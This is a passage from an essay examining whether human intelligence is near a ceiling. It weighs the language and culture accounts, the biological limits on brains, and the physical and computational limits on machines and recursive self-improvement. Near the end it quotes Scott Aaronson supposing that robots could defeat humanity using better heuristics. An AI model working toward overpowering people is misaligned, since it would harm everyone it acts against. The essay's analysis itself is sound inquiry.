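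When Patel suggested that people would seem to such machines as isolated as the Tasmanians, Henrich agreed that machines have great potential to enlarge the collective brain. But he pointed out that many innovations began as copying mistakes or chance meetings, and said he would worry about a system that was too uniform. He and Muthukrishna also argue in their paper that groups can be too well connected. Their example is the electric car, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 and almost vanished after Ford's Model T arrived in 1908. Patel replied that machines could try out many different cultures and copy the best, and Henrich agreed that variety would help.

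The printing press is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky's question implies. The Industrial Revolution came about three centuries after Gutenberg, and China had printed books long before him without industrializing. Henrich attributes Europe's lead mainly to social changes, such as smaller families and greater trust in strangers. But if social changes can bring gains this large, language wasn't the last important improvement in how people think together.

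Yudkowsky concludes that people have probably crossed some thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species is 99 per cent past any of them rather than 10 or 0.03 per cent. He is extremely sceptical that every large threshold is in the past, since people still can't rewrite their own programs or expand onto new hardware. His point about youth is weaker if the step was sudden. The abilities people lack are a better argument that large thresholds remain, although nobody has shown how much each ability would add.

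### Which observations would separate these views?

Under all three versions, machines could still greatly outperform people through speed, memory or numbers. The versions differ on which step happened only once, and so on what would count as evidence against them.

| Version | The one-time step | What it concedes | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | Becoming able to understand anything explicable | Other minds could be faster and remember more | A successful explanation that no person can grasp, even with long study and every aid |
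| Language | Gaining complex language | Machines could be faster, with more memory and many copies | Large, repeated gains among minds that already have language |
| Culture | Starting to accumulate knowledge | Larger and better connected groups could achieve far more | A single mind that solves what large groups with the same knowledge can't |

Universality is hard to test without a time limit, such as one career, because its defenders can always blame a failure on lack of time. Suppose a computer confirms every step of a machine's proof, but the best mathematicians still can't explain why the theorem is true after decades of study. Human understanding would then have a practical limit, whatever might be possible with unlimited time.

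The Decoder's *True general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch accepted a test of general intelligence proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A machine would pass if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it found the solution. Passing would put the machine on a level with people. It would be evidence of something beyond human intelligence only if physicists couldn't follow the explanation.

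Testing the language and culture accounts requires changing the mind while keeping the available knowledge the same, which researchers can do by training language models of different sizes on the same text. Larger models learn more from the same data, which suggests that better minds still help once language and culture exist, though each further gain takes a much larger increase in size. Researchers could also compare a thousand copies of a weaker model that can exchange ideas with a single stronger model, giving both sides the same training data and the same total computing time. If the group did as well on unfamiliar problems, that would support the culture account. If it got stuck on problems that the stronger model solved, numbers and communication would not fully substitute for a better mind.

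## Had evolution run out of ways to improve the brain?

The limits of brain tissue could also set a nearby ceiling on intelligence. Neurons are slow and noisy and use a lot of energy, and the people of Jebel Irhoud already had brains of modern size about 300,000 years ago. If brains stopped growing because living tissue could not support greater intelligence, the ceiling for evolved brains is close to the human level, regardless of what language or culture added.

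### Energy, heat and birth

The human brain gives off about 15 watts (Hofman 2014, *Evolution of the human brain*). That takes about 310 kilocalories a day, or three or four slices of bread, which is easy to get from a supermarket but was much harder for a forager to find. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20 to 40 billion neurons, which use about 9 per cent of their calories, and they may have to forage for up to eight hours a day. Humans have 86 billion neurons, which use 20 per cent of their calories. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks human ancestors could feed so many neurons only because they began to cook about 1.5 million years ago, which let them get many more calories from the same food.

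A larger brain would also produce more heat. Blood carries the heat away, so it would have to be cooler or flow faster. Hofman thinks the heart and blood vessels could evolve to do this, and cites calculations suggesting that heat and energy alone are unlikely to limit the human brain until it is at least ten times its present size.

Birth is a tighter constraint, because a baby's head has to pass through a pelvis shaped for walking upright. But most of the brain's growth comes after birth, so children could develop larger adult brains by growing for longer, without much larger brains at birth. A longer childhood was dangerous when many children died young, and a newborn's brain already uses about 65 per cent of the calories its body burns at rest. Energy and birth probably restrained brain size in the past, but neither limits what neurons can do.

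### Wiring and delay

If every unit in a network has a separate line to every other, U units need U × (U − 1) lines. A thousand units need about one million, and two thousand need about four million. This is impractical in large brains, so each neuron connects to a smaller share of the others. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, connects to about a thousand others. A signal can therefore reach about a million modules in two steps.

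Wiring takes up a greater share of larger primate brains. White matter, which consists of long-distance nerve fibres, makes up 9 per cent of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35 per cent of a human's. In Hofman's model, it would fill about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimetre primate brain, roughly twice the size of a human one. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, a 2021 comparison of primates whose brains differ 350-fold in size, found that larger brains have proportionally fewer long-range connections and longer paths between regions.

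Those connections seem to matter for intelligence. Scientific American describes brain scans in which people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. It also describes a study of 29 people in which those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory. A brain that saves space by cutting long connections may therefore lose some of what it gains from extra neurons.

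Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain. Doubling the width of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, doubles its energy use but makes the signals only about 40 per cent faster, because speed rises with the square root of width. If a brain doubled in volume and kept its shape, each axon would have to be 26 per cent longer. To deliver signals as quickly as before, it would also have to be 59 per cent wider, so it would fill 3.2 times as much space in a brain only twice as large. Large brains partly avoid this by insulating more of their axons with a fatty sheath called myelin, which speeds up signals and saves energy, but insulated axons are bulky.

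### Noise in thin axons

Thinner axons would save space, but random noise limits how thin they can be. A neuron signals with a brief electrical pulse, which it produces by opening ion channels, protein valves that let charged atoms through its membrane. Heat makes these channels open and close at random. One stray opening can set off a false pulse in a very thin axon, but not in a thick one.

*Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) modelled this valve by valve. An axon 0.2 micrometres across, the average width of the thin fibres in the cerebellum, produced about one false pulse a second. The timing of real pulses also became less exact as they travelled, so after 2 millimetres each pulse carried about 2.6 bits of information instead of 3.5. Axons wider than half a micrometre were reliable. Below 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres,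 false pulses were so frequent that the axon was useless.

Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that the limit was higher, 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres, and that axons in the cortex work "pretty close to the physical limit". But the local branches that connect neighbouring neurons in the cortex average 0.3 micrometres across, so many of them could be thinner under either limit. An axon that shrank from 0.3 to 0.1 micrometres would take up a ninth of the space, but its signals would travel about 1.7 times more slowly.

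Cell bodies can't shrink indefinitely either. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, a 2013 modelling study, found that model neurons less than 5 micrometres across fire spontaneously more than ten times a second. They also have too little room for the mitochondria needed to power this firing.

Laughlin doubts that brains have a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He expects "a law of diminishing returns", in which each further improvement takes more resources and achieves less.

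### How far is the human brain from its best size?

Hofman argues that the human brain has nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence, but his model puts the best size at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, roughly two and a half times the human average. As a primate brain grows, the cortex and its wiring take up a larger share of it. The space left for everything else, including the cerebellum and brain stem, is greatest at about 3,500 cubic centimetres and shrinks to nothing at 8,750. He infers that brains larger than the best size would be less efficient. This is plausible, but the model predicts volumes, and nobody has measured how well a brain that large would think.

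He also cites a 1995 model by Cochrane and colleagues, which estimates how much information a brain can process from the speed of its signals and the density of its neural connections. In that model, the human brain processes 20 to 30 per cent less than the optimum, which comes at about twice its present volume. The best brain of this design would therefore process 25 to 43 per cent more than a human one. If the model is right, that is a low ceiling, though nobody knows how much cleverer a person with 43 per cent more processing would be.

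Both results assume that the basic design stays the same. Hofman accepts that new structures could evolve, or that existing ones could become more specialised, but he sees no way to reach a much better brain in small steps. In Scientific American, the biologist Gerhard Roth gives a related reason for pessimism. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains, but their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events share the same basic arrangement. When separate lineages arrive at the same solution, that solution usually has little room for improvement. But this evidence is about tasks that animals have faced for hundreds of millions of years, and no lineage has had nearly as long to evolve circuits for algebra.

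### Human, elephant and whale brains

Elephants and whales have larger brains than people but aren't cleverer, so size isn't all that matters. Most of them seem to have far fewer neurons in the cortex, which handles much of language, planning and reasoning.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.4 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
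| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Pilot whale | 3.6 kg | Not counted | 37 billion (disputed) |

*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but that 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum. This may be because controlling a trunk and communicating with very low sounds take a lot of processing. The elephant's cortex weighs about twice as much as a human's but has a third as many neurons.

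The pilot whale doesn't fit this pattern. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* that it has almost twice as many cortical neurons as a person, and concluded that the number of neurons can't explain why people are cleverer. They used stereology, which means counting cells in small samples under a microscope and scaling up the count. They counted about 200 neurons in each of ten whales, so each neuron counted represented nearly 190 million.

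*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.2 billion neurons in a minke whale's cortex, where an earlier stereological count had found 12.8 billion. The researchers used a different method, breaking the tissue down into a liquid and counting the cell nuclei in drops of it. They think the earlier whale counts sampled too little tissue. The new count covers half the brain of one animal, and the team includes Herculano-Houzel, who helped invent the method and defends the theory that the count supports. Nobody has yet used the method on a pilot whale, so the earlier count of 37 billion for that species is in doubt but has not been refuted.

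Primates can fit so many neurons in the cortex because most of their neurons stay small as the brain grows. By Scientific American's calculation, a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a 45-kilogram brain. In primates, according to Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, brain mass is roughly proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power 1.13. By this rule, a primate brain at Hofman's best size, two and a half times the human one, would have about 190 billion neurons. About 36 billion of these would be in the cortex if the cortex kept its present share.

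People also differ greatly in how many cortical neurons they have. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, reports that in each of three studies some people had at least twice as many as others, for example 25 billion against 10 billion. Part of that spread may be measurement error. Humans probably have more cortical neurons than any other land animal, but that doesn't show that no brain could have more. Elephants and whales could feed a larger cortex more easily than people could, and they may lack one only because more thinking would not have helped them leave more offspring.

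### Why hasn't a better brain already evolved?

If a small change to the brain would make people cleverer at no cost, they should already have it, because natural selection has had millions of years to spread it. If they don't, the change probably has a hidden cost or doesn't work. This argument is called Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, which becomes brilliant after surgery and then declines and dies.

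The argument is a good reason to distrust a pill that promises more intelligence with no side effects. But *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) describes three situations in which people could still improve on what evolution produced.

**Conditions have changed.** A slightly larger brain at birth, or a longer period of brain growth in infancy, would once have killed some mothers and children. Now that food is plentiful and surgeons can perform Caesarean sections, Bostrom and Sandberg think such changes might bring a net benefit. Attention may be another example, since foragers had to notice predators at the edge of their vision, while an accountant would do better to ignore distractions. The same reasoning gives less support to drugs that keep people awake, because sleep probably does more than save energy, so plentiful food doesn't remove the harm of losing it.

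**People want things that selection doesn't favour.** Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. Contraception reduces the number of descendants, but most people who use it consider it a great improvement. Bostrom and Sandberg note that in many modern societies people with higher IQs have fewer children, so selection there may act against a trait that most parents would like their children to have.

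**Evolution can't reach some designs.** An engineer can use materials and tools that no animal can grow, such as copper wire. Evolution also has to work with existing parts. In an earlier version of the Scientific American review, the biologist Heinrich Reichert compares this to building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts.

Evolution can also have too little time to find an improvement. Geneticists often estimate that for most of its history the human population was genetically equivalent to about 10,000 breeding people. Each letter of DNA mutates about 1.2 times per 100 million copies, and a third of those mutations produce any given new letter. A specific single-letter change would therefore appear about once in 12,500 generations, or 350,000 years. Even if it gave its carriers 1 per cent more surviving children, it would have a 98 per cent chance of dying out by chance while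 still rare. On average, a copy that went on to spread would appear about once in 17 million years. If thousands of different changes would help, some will have spread, but many simple improvements may never have appeared or may have died out by chance.

### How much room is left in human genes?

Evolution has also not used up the genetic variation that people already carry. Hsu (2014), a physicist, argues in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* that existing variants could combine to produce someone as far beyond John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person.

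Suppose that 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence, that each comes in a helpful and an unhelpful version, and that the two are equally common. Suppose also that every helpful version adds the same amount, whatever else a person carries. Everyone inherits two copies of each place, so the average person has 10,000 helpful copies out of 20,000. The standard deviation is √(20,000 × ½ × ½) = √5,000, or about 71. Someone with all 20,000 would have 10,000 more than average, which is about 141 standard deviations.

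A person 6 standard deviations above average, Hsu's guess for von Neumann, would have only about 420 more helpful copies than average. The probability of inheriting the best combination is about 1 in 10^6,020, so it would never arise by chance. Hsu's own figure for the best combination is about 100 standard deviations above average, because he uses a simpler rule, the square root of the number of places.

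The result depends heavily on how common the unhelpful versions are. If there are N places and the unhelpful version has frequency q at each, the best combination is √(2Nq/(1 − q)) standard deviations above the average.

| Frequency of the unhelpful version | 1,000 places | 10,000 places |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 141 |
| 10% | 15 | 47 |
| 1% | 4.5 | 14 |

Hsu thinks that most of the unhelpful versions are fairly rare, with frequencies of about 10 to 20 per cent, which suggests 47 to 71 standard deviations instead of 141. His estimate of 10,000 places is also rough. He compared the DNA of several thousand people and found that a difference of one standard deviation in ability went with about 40 genetic differences, but the noise in his method was larger than that.

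Selective breeding has produced large gains in other traits. After more than 100 generations of selection for oil content in maize, the highest and lowest lines differ by 32 times the original standard deviation, and oil content in the high line is still rising. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day. Hsu suggests that no wild hen has ever laid as many.

Even so, nobody should take a figure of 141 literally. It would mean an IQ above 2,200, but IQ scores rank people against other people, and no one knows what such a score would measure. Each helpful copy in the example adds about a fifth of an IQ point, but geneticists can estimate such effects only in people with an ordinary mixture of variants. The same copy might add nothing for someone who already had 19,000 others. Limits on wiring, noise and energy would also apply eventually, because genes can only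 build brains out of neurons.

Simons and Bullaughey (2017), in *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits*, point out that a variant that affects one trait often affects many others, and that for many traits selection favours a middling value. A variant that raises test scores might also raise the risk of an illness, and a person with all 20,000 helpful copies would have all of their harmful effects too. Farm hens are an example of such a trade-off, as many have brittle bones because their eggshells take so much calcium.

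Much of the genetic variation in intelligence could persist without hidden drawbacks, because selection on tiny effects is very slow and new harmful mutations keep arriving. Algernon's law seems to imply that every variant has a drawback, since otherwise the helpful version would already have replaced the other. But if an advantage of 15 IQ points brought 5 per cent more surviving children, one copy worth a fifth of a point would bring only 0.07 per cent more. The helpful version would then take about 6,200 generations, or 174,000 years, to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of copies, even if selection never changed direction.

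The estimate would matter even if it were much too high. If only 15 per cent of the 47 standard deviations in the table were achievable, a person could still be 7 standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, about one person in 800 billion would be that intelligent, and only somewhat over 100 billion people have ever lived. That person's brain would still be made of ordinary human parts, which is a reason to doubt that human-level intelligence is the ceiling for evolved brains, let alone improved ones.

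### Does culture end the evolution of intelligence?

In his 2024 article for Philosophy Now, James Miles argues that people are as intelligent as anything in the universe can naturally become. He thinks evolved intelligence has two ceilings, and that ordinary social animals stop at the lower one because cleverer animals are better at cheating one another, which breaks up large groups. Baboons live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, and chimpanzees rarely in groups of more than a hundred. In his view, humans got past this ceiling because their brains became complex enough for shared ideas, which can hold together thousands of strangers.

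Miles argues that their escape created the higher ceiling. In his account, once culture holds groups together, behaviour no longer expresses natural selection, so selection stops raising intelligence. He concludes that any intelligent aliens would also have an average IQ of around 100.

But selection continues after groups become cultural. It requires only inherited differences that affect how many children survive, and culture often creates new ones. Several herding peoples evolved the ability to digest milk as adults after their ancestors began keeping animals for it. The variants associated with test results also became more common in western Eurasia after farming began, whatever the reason. In many modern societies, people with high IQs have fewer children on average, which is another sign that selection continues. It also suggests that Miles could be right that selection no longer favours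 greater intelligence. But if so, the cause is the present pattern of births, which could change.

The timing is also a problem for Miles. Human ancestors were making stone tools, and probably teaching one another how, before most of the increase in their brain size. If culture had ended selection for intelligence, that increase should have stopped early. Miles could reply that he means only the kind of culture that unites large groups of strangers. He would then need to show when that kind of culture began, and why selection for planning or learning would have ended then.

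Even if selection did end there, different species would not all stop at the same level. A species that needed more intelligence to form large groups, or that had already become more intelligent for some other reason, would stop at a higher level. The average human IQ of 100 is not evidence of a universal level either, because psychologists scale the tests to make the average 100.

Miles's argument is about why evolution would stop improving the brain, not about what a brain or a machine could do. His claim that humans are the smartest beings the universe can get to "naturally" follows from it, but his broader claim that much higher intellects can't exist does not.

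## How much more thinking do physics and mathematics allow?

Machines don't have to run on neurons, so the limits of brain tissue don't apply to them. But any machine needs time, space and energy to compute, and some problems are hard for every possible mind. Human intelligence would be near the highest level any physical system could reach only if it were already close to these wider limits.

### How fast could a mind run?

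Transistors, the switches in computer chips, can turn on and off billions of times a second, whereas even fast neurons fire only a few hundred times. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this difference to estimate how fast a machine could think. They take 100 firings a second as the limit for neurons, which makes transistors at least ten million times faster. They estimate that even if a machine needed 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike, it would think 10,000 times faster than a person and could get through a forty-year career in about a day and a half.

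The estimate counts only steps that must happen in sequence, because a machine can do the others in parallel on extra transistors. A thousand steps would be enough to follow a pulse whose strength changes at 999 points along its path, with each change depending on the one before. This leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that took well over 1,000 sequential steps. They don't claim that 1,000 steps could simulate a neuron's chemistry.

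Some neurons fire several hundred times a second rather than 100, which would lower the figure to a few thousand. Chips also spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory, so a real machine might be slower still. Even so, physics does not limit thought to the speed of neurons.

Because no signal can travel faster than light, a machine has to trade thinking speed against size. Signals in the fastest nerve fibres travel at about 100 metres a second and take 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light in a glass fibre travels about 300 kilometres in that time, so signals could cross a machine as wide as Belgium as quickly as they cross a brain. A machine that thought 10,000 times faster than a brain would have to fit within 30 metres to keep the same ratio of signalling time to thinking time.

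### How little energy does thinking need?

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. Before the erasure, a memory cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one known state. Total disorder can't decrease, so the cell's surroundings must become more disordered, which means that the cell has to give off heat. The least possible amount is

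E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) applied this limit to the brain. At body temperature (310 kelvin), erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. The true maximum is lower, because cells may use as much as 40 per cent of the brain's energy on upkeep instead of signalling.

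Carlsmith also estimated how much arithmetic a computer would need to do to perform tasks as well as a brain, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a sum or multiplication of two numbers. He thought 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs a second was a plausible range, 10^15 would probably be enough, and there was less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. Software that uses the arithmetic well might be very hard to create.

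An erasure is a loss of information and a FLOP is an arithmetic operation, so dividing 7 × 10^21 by 10^15 does not show that the brain works seven million times below the physical limit. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit answer loses about 8 bits, so 7 × 10^21 erasures would allow about 10^21 such multiplications. Today's multiplier circuits erase many more bits along the way, so with them the same number of erasures would allow only about 10^19.

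Some calculations lose no information. Splitting 15 into the primes 3 and 5 need not erase anything, because multiplying them gives 15 back, but splitting a very large number this way takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The figure of 10^15 also describes what a computer would need, and the brain may not do anything like FLOPs. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute says that how to make this kind of estimate correctly is a subtle question, and he thinks a rigorous version would take a large research project.

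The comparison is more useful for machines. A 20-watt computer at Landauer's limit could do about a million times as much 8-bit arithmetic as Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain. If matching a brain instead takes 10^17 FLOPs a second, the factor is 10,000. No one can build such a computer, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes such limits as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

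### Is the brain already close to the practical limit?

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the practical limits are much closer. Heat makes small switches unreliable, so an ordinary switch needs about 50 times Landauer's minimum energy to work dependably, and sending signals along wires uses energy too. He estimates that the brain's wiring is within about a factor of ten of the best possible for its layout. If he is right, a machine that matched the brain would already have made most of the possible improvement, leaving little room for a sudden leap beyond it.

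*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that physics doesn't require these energy losses. A circuit could recover most of the energy it uses to hold a bit. Moving a bit doesn't require a minimum amount of energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which lose this energy as heat, and that reversible computers, which would recover it, may never be practical. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what engineers will manage to build.

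Neither position implies a low ceiling on intelligence, because efficiency determines how much thinking a mind gets from each joule, not how many joules it can use. A machine no more efficient than a brain could do a million times as much computing if it had 20 megawatts, about as much electricity as 20,000 homes use. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* made the related point that brains could be as efficient as possible by one measure and very wasteful by another. Evolution had to limit how much food a brain needs, but a company with a power station can use more energy to save time.

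### How much room is left altogether?

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, adds up the possible improvements in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. Forethought describes its estimates as rough.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 10^12 times |
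| Better chips of the present type | About 200 times |
| Better chips of any type, up to Landauer's limit | About 10^6 times |
| More chips, powered by sunlight reaching the Earth | About 10^5 times |
| More chips, powered by the Sun's whole output | About 10^14 times |

The software figure is the least certain, and the largest except for the one for the Sun's whole output. Forethought assumes that a person learns from about 10^24 operations in a lifetime, and projected that OpenAI's GPT-6 would take about 10^29 to train. If the operations were equally useful, the brain would be 100,000 times more efficient at learning. Closing that gap would only make machines as efficient as people. Forethought adds a further factor of 10^4 to 10^10 for better teaching material and better algorithms than the brain's, so its estimate of the room above human level depends on this additional judgement.

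Better software and chips together could allow about 10^18 times as much thinking. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, reaching the 10^18 limit would take about 30 years, but Forethought warns that progress could slow long before then.

Physics permits far more thinking than human brains do. Carlsmith cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations a second, though its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion.

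### Problems that stay hard

Extra computing helps very little with some problems. Suppose a puzzle has yes-or-no variables and a list of rules that the answers must satisfy. Brute force means trying every combination, and each extra variable doubles the number of combinations. A computer that tests 10^15 combinations a second can try every combination for 66 variables in a day. A computer a million times faster can manage only 86 variables, because 2^20 is about a million.

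Forecasts of chaotic systems have a similar limit. In such a system, a small error in measuring the starting point grows exponentially. If it grows by a factor of about 2.7 in a time τ, an error that starts at ε reaches ε × e^(t/τ) after a time t. A forecast that can tolerate an error of Δ therefore lasts for

t = τ ln(Δ/ε).

Measuring the starting conditions a million times more accurately extends a forecast by τ × ln(1,000,000), or about 14τ, where τ is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e. If τ were two days, the forecaster would gain about four weeks. Weather forecasters would probably gain less, because errors on the scale of a cloud grow much faster than errors on the scale of a continent.

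| Improvement in computing or measurement | Extra variables by brute force | Extra error-growth times in a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10 | 7 |
| 1 million times | 20 | 14 |
| 1 billion times | 30 | 21 |
| 10^18 times | 60 | 41 |

Even if engineers achieved Forethought's whole 10^18 from software and chips, a brute-force search could handle only 60 more variables.

### Why better minds could still do much better

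These limits apply to a schoolchild, a great scientist and any machine, but they don't make the three equally good at solving problems. Trying every combination is a poor way to search. A rule that two variables can't both be "yes" eliminates a quarter of all combinations at once, and a good program finds many such shortcuts. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which argues that hard problems won't keep AI weak, describes a program that solved a planning problem with nearly 20 million yes-or-no variables in 14.5 seconds.

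Route planning is another example. There are about 3 × 10^23 possible round trips through 25 cities. Yet programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 places, and a route through 1.9 million that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, mostly describes exact methods that must work in every case. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that the theory therefore puts no practical bound on what AI or people can do. A mind can accept a nearly perfect answer, use a method that occasionally fails, or exploit whatever is special about a particular case. It can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates badly does much better once someone paints lines on the floor.

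*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who makes the same point about the conjecture that P ≠ NP. If the conjecture is true, some problems have answers that are easy to check but that no computer can always find quickly. Aaronson writes that robots wouldn't need to solve such problems to defeat humanity. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution.

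Even the hardest cases may be easier than experts thought. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that some search problems need time that grows exponentially with their size in the worst case, whatever the method. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it among the results AI produced in 2026.

Chaos is harder to get around, because no amount of intelligence can recover information that nobody measured. But someone who can't predict a system may still be able to control it. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a palm will be leaning in five minutes, but a practised person can keep it upright with small hand movements. The physicist Freeman Dyson summarised a lecture on weather in which von Neumann argued that people would predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Control works only where someone can measure the system often and push it in time,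 which is harder with a hurricane than with a broom.

These limits would show that people are near the ceiling only if people already got nearly the best possible results. In search they don't, since no unaided person could solve a puzzle with 20 million variables. In forecasting it depends on the system, and people may be close to the limit for a coin toss but far from it for the shape of a protein.

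### Do returns to intelligence diminish?

A distant ceiling would matter less if each step towards it were much harder than the one before. Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument that intelligent machines will design ever more intelligent successors. The argument relies on an increase in intelligence bringing at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls a proportionality thesis. In his example of how this could fail, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation and then a 2.5 per cent gain.

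If the gains keep halving, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. But gains can also shrink more slowly. The table compares Chalmers's example with gains that stay at 10 per cent and with gains equal to 10 per cent divided by the generation number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on).

| Generations | Steady 10% gains | 10% divided by the generation number | Gains that halve each time |
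|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 times | 1.33 times | 1.21 times |
| 100 | 13,800 times | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| 1,000 | 2.5 × 10^41 times | 2.10 times | 1.21 times |

The middle column has diminishing returns but eventually passes any level, while the right-hand column has a ceiling close to its starting point. Diminishing returns therefore imply that people are near a ceiling only if the returns diminish fast enough for the gains to add up to a small total.

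Yudkowsky describes an even more pessimistic possibility, an "intelligence fizzle". If a machine that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gains only log(w), reinvesting the gain adds almost nothing. With w = 1,000, the first gain is 6.908 (using natural logarithms), and reinvesting it raises the gain to 6.915. On this view, millions of von Neumanns would achieve only slightly more than one would.

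His main evidence against this is human evolution. If each gain in ability required exponentially more selection, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from the earlier australopithecines to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't take ten times as long. He admits that this argument is very oversimplified. The argument also assumes that the two steps brought comparable gains in ability, which fossils can't confirm.

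*Complexity no Bar to AI* discusses a similar argument by the writer Ramez Naam. Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only √2 (about 1.4) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The essay replies that the AI could match its own intelligence by copying itself. More importantly, Naam holds the amount of computing fixed. If each improvement takes more computing, a machine can use more, as long as it can get the hardware.

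The essay argues that small advantages can matter a great deal even if returns to computing diminish. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse and doesn't seem 11 times as clever, but humans, with 113 times as many as a cat, have remade much of the planet. Advantages also add up over repeated contests. Someone who wins 94 games in 100 will win a best-of-five match about 998 times in 1,000. Chalmers similarly points out that only a modest difference in design ability separated Alan Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance.

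The sceptics' best evidence comes from the history of technology. Thorstad argues, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, that AI researchers, like human ones, will face diminishing returns because the easiest discoveries have already been made. The slowest component to improve, such as data storage, may also limit progress. A second *Summary* reports his view that better hardware has brought diminishing gains in intelligence for fifty years. That judgement depends on how one measures intelligence, as chess ratings showed.

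In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, the research group Epoch AI finds it plausible that automated AI research would quickly produce machines far better than human experts, but it questions whether a shortage of very able workers is the main limit on technological progress. If experiments or factories are the bottleneck, a much better mind might exist and still change the world slowly.

### What could grow without bound?

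Not all of the more pessimistic models imply a ceiling. CITP suggests that machine intelligence might grow at a rate proportional only to the logarithm of its current level. Intelligence would then grow roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is slightly faster than linear growth and has no limit.

Hyperbolic growth is the other extreme. Its growth rate itself rises with the quantity that is growing. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, the total would become infinite after two years. Genewein and colleagues note that limited resources normally slow such growth long before that point and bend it into an S-shaped curve. They leave open where AI would level off, and they can't say how much extra computing will increase capability. Capability might rise in proportion to computing, or by only a fixed amount for each tenfold increase.

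Marcus Hutter, a co-author of that report, argued in 2012 that an explosion in speed is not the same as an explosion in intelligence. If a whole society ran inside computers that kept getting faster, outsiders would see its history speed up. Its members would become no more intelligent, and they would not notice the change, because their thoughts and surroundings would speed up together.

The Legg-Hutter score has a fixed maximum, so intelligence measured that way can't grow without bound. A physical machine also has finite time and memory, so there is some best program for it. But physics allows enough computing to run programs that no brain could run.

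### Which ceiling does each limit concern?

| Limit | What it restricts | Which ceiling it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, noisy neurons | The speed and size of brains | Evolved and improved brains |
| Landauer's limit | Conventional computing per joule | Any physical system that erases information |
| Speed of light | Being both very large and very fast | Any physical system |
| Exponential search and chaos | Results on particular problems | Any physical system, for those problems only |
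| Diminishing returns | How quickly intelligence can rise | None, unless the gains add up to a finite total |

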